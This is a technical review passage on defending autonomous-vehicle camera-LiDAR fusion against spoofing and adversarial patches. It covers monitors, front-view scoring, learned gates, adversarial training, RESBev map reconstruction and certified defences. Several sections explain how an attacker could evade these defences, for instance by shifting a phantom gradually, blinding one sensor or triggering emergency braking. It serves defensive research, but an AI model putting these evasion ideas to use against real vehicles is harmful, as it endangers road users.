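Engineers often try to explain a network's decision with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most. The heatmap may not show where an attack would work. For example, Cheng and colleagues expect an ordinary heatmap to highlight the objects, but the patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss them.

A spoofed input is harder to inspect inside learned features because many heatmaps multiply a feature's current value by its effect on the score. Suppose the score for a car is 2a + 5b, where a is a feature on the car and b is a feature on the road. In an ordinary image, a is 1 and b is 0, so the car contributes 2 and the road contributes 0. The heatmap therefore highlights only the car, even though a patch that changes b to −0.3 would lower the score from 2 to 0.5.

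The sensitivity measure described earlier searches for such changes directly. It took Cheng and colleagues about 1.2 hours per scene on one graphics processor, so it can help engineers test a network before use but cannot monitor a moving vehicle. It also identifies places where an attack could work but does not detect whether one is under way.

### Keeping the sensor data

With intermediate fusion, the software can still keep the original point cloud and images while the network processes them, then use them to check the detected objects. Shadow-Catcher needs only the point cloud and the boxes, however the detector produced them. Hallyburton and colleagues ran it on AVOD and EPNet, which both fuse features. Its poor results there came from the check itself and the boxes it received, not from any need to read the features.

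Any test on the fused map could also run on the original sensor data, because a program could first compute the map from that data. At the same false alarm rate, the best possible test on the sensor data therefore detects at least as many attacks as the best possible test on the map. This greatly weakens the claim that feature-level fusion makes spoofing impossible to inspect.

The same argument applies to object lists, where it counts against late fusion. A list of 20 objects with ten values each contains 200 numbers, while the fused map above contains 2.56 million. The map may preserve traces of a shadow or a weak camera detection that the list leaves out. An object list is easier to inspect because its values have known meanings, even though it may contain less evidence.

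In practice, a monitor may not be optimal. One trained on a limited number of attacks might learn more easily from features than from raw images, because the network has already removed much of the detail unrelated to objects, such as the texture of a wall. Whether features make detection harder is therefore partly an empirical question.

The results for CARLO and Shadow-Catcher do not show whether spoofing is harder to detect in learned features, because both methods inspect points and boxes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say that their review discusses the stealthiness of attacks only occasionally, not systematically. A direct test would apply the same attacks to one system and train separate monitors on the raw data, each sensor's features, the fused map and the final objects. Researchers would set every monitor to the same false alarm rate and include cases where sensors disagree without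 an attack, such as in darkness or glare.

The software must store the exact frames that produced each box, with correct timestamps, or the check could flag a delay as an attack. The checks also take time. Shadow-Catcher needed an average of 4.4 ms for a real car on a desktop processor, so checking 20 cars one after another would take 88 ms of the 100 ms between object lists.

An adversarial patch creates no physical inconsistency in the image, so the useful evidence may be in the other sensor. If the patch hides a stopped car, a solid cluster of LiDAR points with no matching detection box would reveal the car, but it would not show which features the patch had changed.

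## Limiting the effect of a corrupted sensor

Hardware protections make a sensor harder to spoof, and attack detectors check for signs of spoofing. Other defences limit how much the false data that still get through can change the detected objects or the vehicle's driving. They can act before fusion, inside the fusion network, on the map the network produces or on the vehicle's speed.

### Front-view scores

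Sequential view fusion (SVF) changes how a LiDAR detector processes the point cloud. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* presents it alongside CARLO. It has three steps:

1. **Front view.** The software arranges the points in a grid as seen from the LiDAR, with a column for each horizontal angle and a row for each vertical angle.
2. **Scoring.** A neural network gives each point in the grid a probability of belonging to a vehicle.
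3. **Detection.** The software attaches the probability to the point's 3D coordinates, and an ordinary 3D detector processes the result.

This resembles point painting, except that the scores come from the LiDAR itself. In the front view, a real car's points form a compact cluster next to those of the object partly hiding it, while a sparse phantom's points are scattered among points on the road.

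Simply adding the front view to a network does not help. The researchers built two versions of PointPillars that combined front-view features with the usual ones, and spoofing succeeded as often as before because the usual features still dominated. SVF computes the scores before detection, so the detector receives them with every point.

SVF cut the strongest attack's success rate from over 95% to under 4.5%, about half the rate with CARLO. It also slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, average precision fell from 0.769 to 0.741 for PointPillars and from 0.786 to 0.766 for PointRCNN. To use SVF, engineers have to redesign and retrain the detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues consider infeasible for some algorithms. In their tests, SVF protected PointPillars from naive spoofing only when the phantom was close in front of the vehicle.

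An attacker who knows about SVF would try to raise the front-view scores. When the researchers tried this by moving and rotating the false points, the average score stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for a real vehicle. But they acknowledge that with around 1,500 well-placed points, no model could tell the phantom from a real car. Sato and colleagues have since injected over 6,000 points into an older LiDAR's data. SVF also can't help when an attack deletes a real car's points, because there are no points left to score.

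### Estimating each sensor's reliability

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each sensor is before combining the data. Zhou and colleagues outline such a design for camera-radar systems, based on their finding that blurred images do far more damage than false radar points. They present it as a direction for research and have not tested it.

An estimate based on one sensor alone is not enough, they argue, because an attacked sensor can produce a wrong result with high confidence. They therefore suggest also measuring how much the sensors disagree, for example about distance:

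e = |d_C − d_R| / (σ_C + σ_R + ε)

where d_C and d_R are the distances from the camera and radar, σ_C and σ_R are their estimated uncertainties, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the radar measures a stopped car at 20 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, and a falsified camera image puts it at 30 m with an uncertainty of 2 m. Then e, the difference between the two distances divided by the sum of their uncertainties, is 4, a clear warning. If the attacker also blurs the image so that the camera's uncertainty rises to 10 m, e falls to 0.95 and the disagreement looks ordinary. The software would need to treat the sudden rise in uncertainty as a warning too.

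A large e does not show which sensor is faulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. An attacker could respond by moving the false object gradually, as in the attacks on tracking.

### Training with missing sensors

Inside the fusion network, the simplest defence is to switch off one sensor at random during training. The network then minimises an average of three errors:

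L = (1 − p_C − p_L) · ℓ(C, L) + p_C · ℓ(0, L) + p_L · ℓ(C, 0)

where ℓ is the detection error, C and L are the camera and LiDAR data, 0 stands for missing data, and p_C and p_L are the chances of switching off each sensor. The method adds no computing time on the road. It can cost some clean accuracy, because the network spends part of its training on situations in which it has less information.

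This training suits a blinded camera or a failed LiDAR better than a targeted attack. An attack that deletes the points of a stopped car at 20 m leaves the rest of the point cloud intact, so the input doesn't match the pattern the network learned to associate with a missing LiDAR. If road points are ignored, the area where the car stood looks the same as an empty lane.

Engineers could instead delete the LiDAR points of individual objects during training. The network would then learn to report a car from the camera image alone, even where the LiDAR measured no obstacle. That would help against attacks that remove objects from the LiDAR data, but it would also make the network more likely to report a false car in the image as real.

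### Why a learned gate can favour a false signal

A gate is a small network that adjusts the weight of each sensor from frame to frame. If both sensors' features lie on the same map, the fused features can be

F = w_C · F_C + w_L · F_L, with w_C + w_L = 1

In fog, for example, the gate can lower the LiDAR weight w_L because the returns are weak and scattered. The gate adds little computing time and can improve accuracy in bad weather.

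However, the gate only learns which data look unreliable. Suppose the training set contains 9,000 clear frames, in which the LiDAR is right about an object 99% of the time, and 1,000 foggy frames, in which it is right 60% of the time. A gate trained on these frames learns to give the LiDAR a high weight whenever its data look clear. A dense phantom 20 m ahead has sharp, strong returns, so the gate gives the LiDAR a high weight here too. Training did not penalise this weighting because clear-looking cars in the data were usually real.

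An attacker who knows about the gate can also use it to reduce the influence of the uncorrupted sensor. Shining a light into the camera lowers w_C and raises w_L, which gives a LiDAR phantom more influence than it would have in a network with fixed weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing the weights separately for each part of the scene, so that damage in one area does not reduce a sensor's influence everywhere. This would limit the light's effect on other areas, but not on the area the attacker chose.

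They also propose training the gate on results instead of appearance. For each training frame, engineers would measure the error of a camera-only path, a mainly radar path and a fused path, then set the target weight of path k to

α_k = exp(−L_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−L_j/τ)

where L_k is the error of path k and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best path. With errors of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.7 and τ = 0.5, the targets are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The gate would learn to favour the path that gave the right answer, however clean the other data looked. But it could learn this for spoofing only if the training frames included convincing false signals, and only if something in the input distinguished them from real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any such gate on kinds of corruption that it has not met in training.

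### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. In each round, engineers search for the most damaging change to the current network's input, then update the network to give the correct answer despite it:

minimise over θ: average of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the sensor data, y for the correct objects, δ for the attacker's change and Δ for the set of changes the attacker can make. If the search takes ten steps, each training round needs roughly eleven times the usual computation, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

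Researchers differ in how much they trust adversarial training. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) note that stronger attacks have broken most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee, except adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues warn that networks trained this way can still fail against new kinds of attack. Both claims can be true, because the training protects against the changes in Δ. A network trained in 2020 against 200 false points would not have been trained against 6,000.

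For fusion, the choice of Δ again involves the trade-off between phantoms and removals. A network trained to reject car-shaped points where the image shows empty road may also reject a real car in the dark. Training against removal attacks pushes the weights in the opposite direction.

Ordinary training methods can themselves make detectors vulnerable. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors, including one that combines camera and LiDAR data, on simulated LiDAR attacks in recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. In one attack, a phantom vehicle of 100 to 1,000 points stays 15–20 m ahead of the autonomous vehicle for 3.2 seconds. Detectors that scored better on clean data tended to resist object-removal attacks better but to report phantoms more often.

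The researchers trace the weakness to a common way of enlarging training sets, in which engineers paste the LiDAR points of recorded objects into other scenes and label them as real. The benchmark similarly creates its phantoms by replaying the points of recorded vehicles in new places, so a detector trained on pasted cars has in effect been trained to report them. Real spoofing is less precise, so the benchmark may overstate the problem.

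The removal results also need caution, because the benchmark counts a removal as successful if no box matches the target, which would include cars that a weaker detector misses even without an attack. Even so, the study gives engineers something easy to change. They could leave out the pasted objects, or paste some without a plausible shadow and label them as false, and measure the effect on clean accuracy.

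### Rebuilding the map from earlier frames

RESBev, which Zhuo and colleagues published in March 2026, works on the bird's-eye-view map after the network has computed it. An earlier test by the same team found that a prediction from past frames was more accurate than a mixture of past and corrupted current data. RESBev starts from such a prediction and adds current information selectively:

1. **Compression.** One network reduces the previous map from 200 × 200 cells to 25 × 25, and another encodes the vehicle's own movement.
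2. **Prediction.** A third network predicts the current compressed map, and a decoder expands it to full size.
3. **Comparison.** Cross-attention uses the predicted map as the query and searches the current map for matching information.
4. **Reconstruction.** The software adds that information to the prediction, with a learned gate α between 0 and 1:

f_rec = f_pred + α · CrossAttn(f_pred, f_current)

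RESBev was trained on pairs of nuScenes frames. The current frame was always corrupted, and the previous one sometimes was. The training target was the map from the uncorrupted current frame. The training corruptions were fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two adversarial image attacks. Testing also covered snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third adversarial attack.

The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

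| Images | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Corruptions used in training | 33.8 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 70.9 |
| New corruptions | 27.9 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 70.9 |

RESBev recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and slightly improved scores on clean data. It slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second, adding about 46 milliseconds per frame. This delay is modest, but even without RESBev, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would cover more than 5 m between frames.

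The recovery was less complete when the task was to mark vehicles on the map cell by cell. SimpleBEV, a camera-only network, had an IoU of 0.557 on clean images and 0.155 under the training corruptions. RESBev raised the IoU on corrupted images to 0.328. This result hardly changed with the severity of the corruption. Under fog, the IoU with RESBev was 0.338 at the mildest level and 0.336 at the strongest, while that of the unprotected network fell from 0.224 to 0.124. RESBev seems to rely largely on its prediction even when the corruption is mild, and to recover little of the useful detail that remains in the images.

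When a new car drives into the scene, the comparison step has to add it to the prediction, but that step favours information that agrees with the prediction. RESBev could therefore delay detecting a real car for the same reason that it suppresses a sudden phantom.

### When the earlier frames are corrupted too

RESBev feeds each reconstructed map into the next prediction, so an error could grow over time. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with Lift-Splat-Shoot by corrupting every frame in a sequence. After 50 frames, IoU had fallen by at most 2.2% of its value after the first. Errors from general image damage evidently do not build up much.

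A consistent false object is harder to handle than noise or fog, which do not describe a particular object and which the network learned to remove. A phantom car that stays in one place on the road behaves like a parked car, so once it enters the reconstructed map, the predictor is likely to carry it forward. With the earlier example update, which keeps 80% of the old map, a phantom would reach about two-thirds of its full strength after five frames. RESBev would delay such a phantom, then help preserve it after the attack ended.

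As with tracking, a removal attack would work better if it began before the stopped car came into range, because then no earlier map would contain the car.

The published tests cover neither case. They altered only camera images, so BEVFusion had genuine LiDAR data throughout, and they did not include an attack optimised against RESBev itself. The sequences in *ATLAS* alternate between 32 clean and 32 spoofed frames, so researchers could use them to compare how RESBev responds while its history is clean and after the phantom has entered it.

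### Separate detectors as a monitor

A vehicle can also run a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector beside the fused network. It can then compare the two detectors' object lists, which intermediate fusion alone does not allow. Zhou and colleagues propose a similar design, also untested, in which software can blend or switch between camera-only, mainly radar and fused paths when one sensor becomes unusable.

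| Scene 20 m ahead | LiDAR-only detector | Camera-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR phantom on empty road | Car | Nothing |
| Real car in darkness | Car | Nothing |
| Real car deleted from the LiDAR data | Nothing | Car |
| False car in the image | Nothing | Car |
| Adversarial object that fools both | Nothing | Nothing |

The first two scenes give the same result, as do the next two, so a monitor that deleted or added objects would face the same choice as a late-fusion rule. However, a monitor can instead leave the fused list unchanged and make the vehicle drive more carefully, without having to decide whether the car exists.

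The extra detectors need computing power. Engineers could save some by attaching small detection layers to the fused network's own camera and LiDAR encoders, but a patch that corrupts the camera encoder's output would then affect the monitor as well.

Ordinary disagreement between the detectors is a bigger obstacle. By the counts of Cao, Jaber and colleagues, about a third of all detected cars would appear in only one of the two detectors' outputs, and each would trigger an alarm. With five detected cars in view and independent errors, 86% of frames would trigger at least one alarm. A usable monitor would have to consider only nearby objects in the vehicle's path and raise an alarm only if the disagreement persisted. At ten frames a second, even one false alarm per thousand frames would mean 36 an hour.

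### Slowing down or stopping

Slower driving gives the software more time to resolve a disagreement. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² has 1.4 seconds before it must brake for a stopped car 20 m ahead, compared with 0.4 seconds at 15 m/s.

The warning has to come early, though. Slowing gently from 15 to 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 31 m, so the vehicle would need to start braking about 51 m from the stopped car. If the monitor first detects the conflict at 20 m, the only useful response is to brake hard immediately. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception* recommends emergency braking when an attacker can inject enough points to imitate a real car.

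A simple calculation shows why planners would brake even on weak evidence. If p is the probability that the car is real, braking has the lower expected cost when

p > B / (B + H)

where B is the cost of braking for nothing and H is the cost of hitting a real car. If a collision is 100 times as costly, the vehicle should brake whenever p is above about 1%. In the earlier late-fusion example, a LiDAR phantom contradicted by a working camera had a probability of 17%. The fusion rule rejected it, but this calculation would still stop the vehicle.

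The fallback is easier to attack than the fusion network. An attacker has to deceive the network to create a phantom in the fused list, but can trigger the fallback by making the sensors disagree or by blinding one of them. In the error graph by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, hard braking requires an error close to the vehicle, which is difficult to produce with LiDAR spoofing. A monitor that slowed the vehicle for more distant sensor conflicts would remove that difficulty.

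The vehicle could reduce the harm by slowing gently for a distant or brief conflict and braking hard only for a close, persistent one. An attacker could still hold up traffic, but would be less likely to cause a rear-end collision. Stopping at the roadside is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the vehicle needs trustworthy sensors to find a free space and steer into it.

### Certified defences

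A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the result. Even an attacker who knows everything about the system can succeed only by making a larger change.

*MMCert* provides such a guarantee for models with several inputs. The method picks a small random sample of the elements of each input, such as pixels, and runs the model on these samples. It repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If an attacker has altered only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them, so most of the answers stay the same.

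Let n_i be the number of pixels in input i, k_i the number sampled and r_i the number altered. The chance that a sample avoids every altered pixel is

q = Π_i C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Apart from small rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

where p_A is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Both bounds come from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen statistical confidence.

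Wang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI images, with a network that combines a colour image and a depth image to mark which pixels show drivable road. Each image had 465,750 pixels, but the network received only 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per run. The final answer came from 100 runs. The method gave stronger guarantees than an earlier one designed for a single input.

The certified changes are still very small. Even if every vote agreed and the shares were known exactly, q would have to be at least 0.5, which with these settings allows about 32 altered pixels in each image, whereas the back of a car 20 m away covers about 6,750 pixels in the earlier example camera. At a hundred runs per frame, a system that updates ten times a second would also need 1,000 runs a second.

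By the same formula, this approach is far from covering LiDAR spoofing. Smaller samples extend the guarantee to more altered points, but to tolerate 6,000 of them, each sample could contain only about one point in 8,700. A nearby car with 2,000 points would usually have none in the sample, so no detector could find it.

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify 3D detection instead of road marking. Their guarantee covers a real car ahead that turns by up to 30° either way or stands 10 to 15 m away. They add random noise to the image and point cloud, take the median output over many noisy copies, and prove a limit on how much that median can change between closely spaced test positions. For rotation, this took 600 steps of 0.1° with 1,000 noisy copies each. Most of this work happens before the vehicle is in use.

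For each type of change, the table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the guarantee held over the full range. "Detected" means a confidence above 0.8, and "located" means an IoU above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
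| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four detectors found every car in the unaltered test data. Only CLOCs had a guarantee for both detection and location over the full ranges. FocalsConv also combines both sensors but had no guarantee for distance, so adding a sensor did not reliably strengthen the guarantee.

In these tests, the car really turns or moves, and both sensors record the change correctly. The certificate does not cover false points over an empty road or missing points on a real car.

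*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends randomized smoothing to inputs of different kinds. It gives a joint guarantee for changes to words and to an image, and tests the method on filtering unsafe combinations of text and images. LiDAR spoofing also mixes two kinds of change, since it can add or delete points and shift the distances of others. However, a guarantee for driving would have to cover thousands of points at once.
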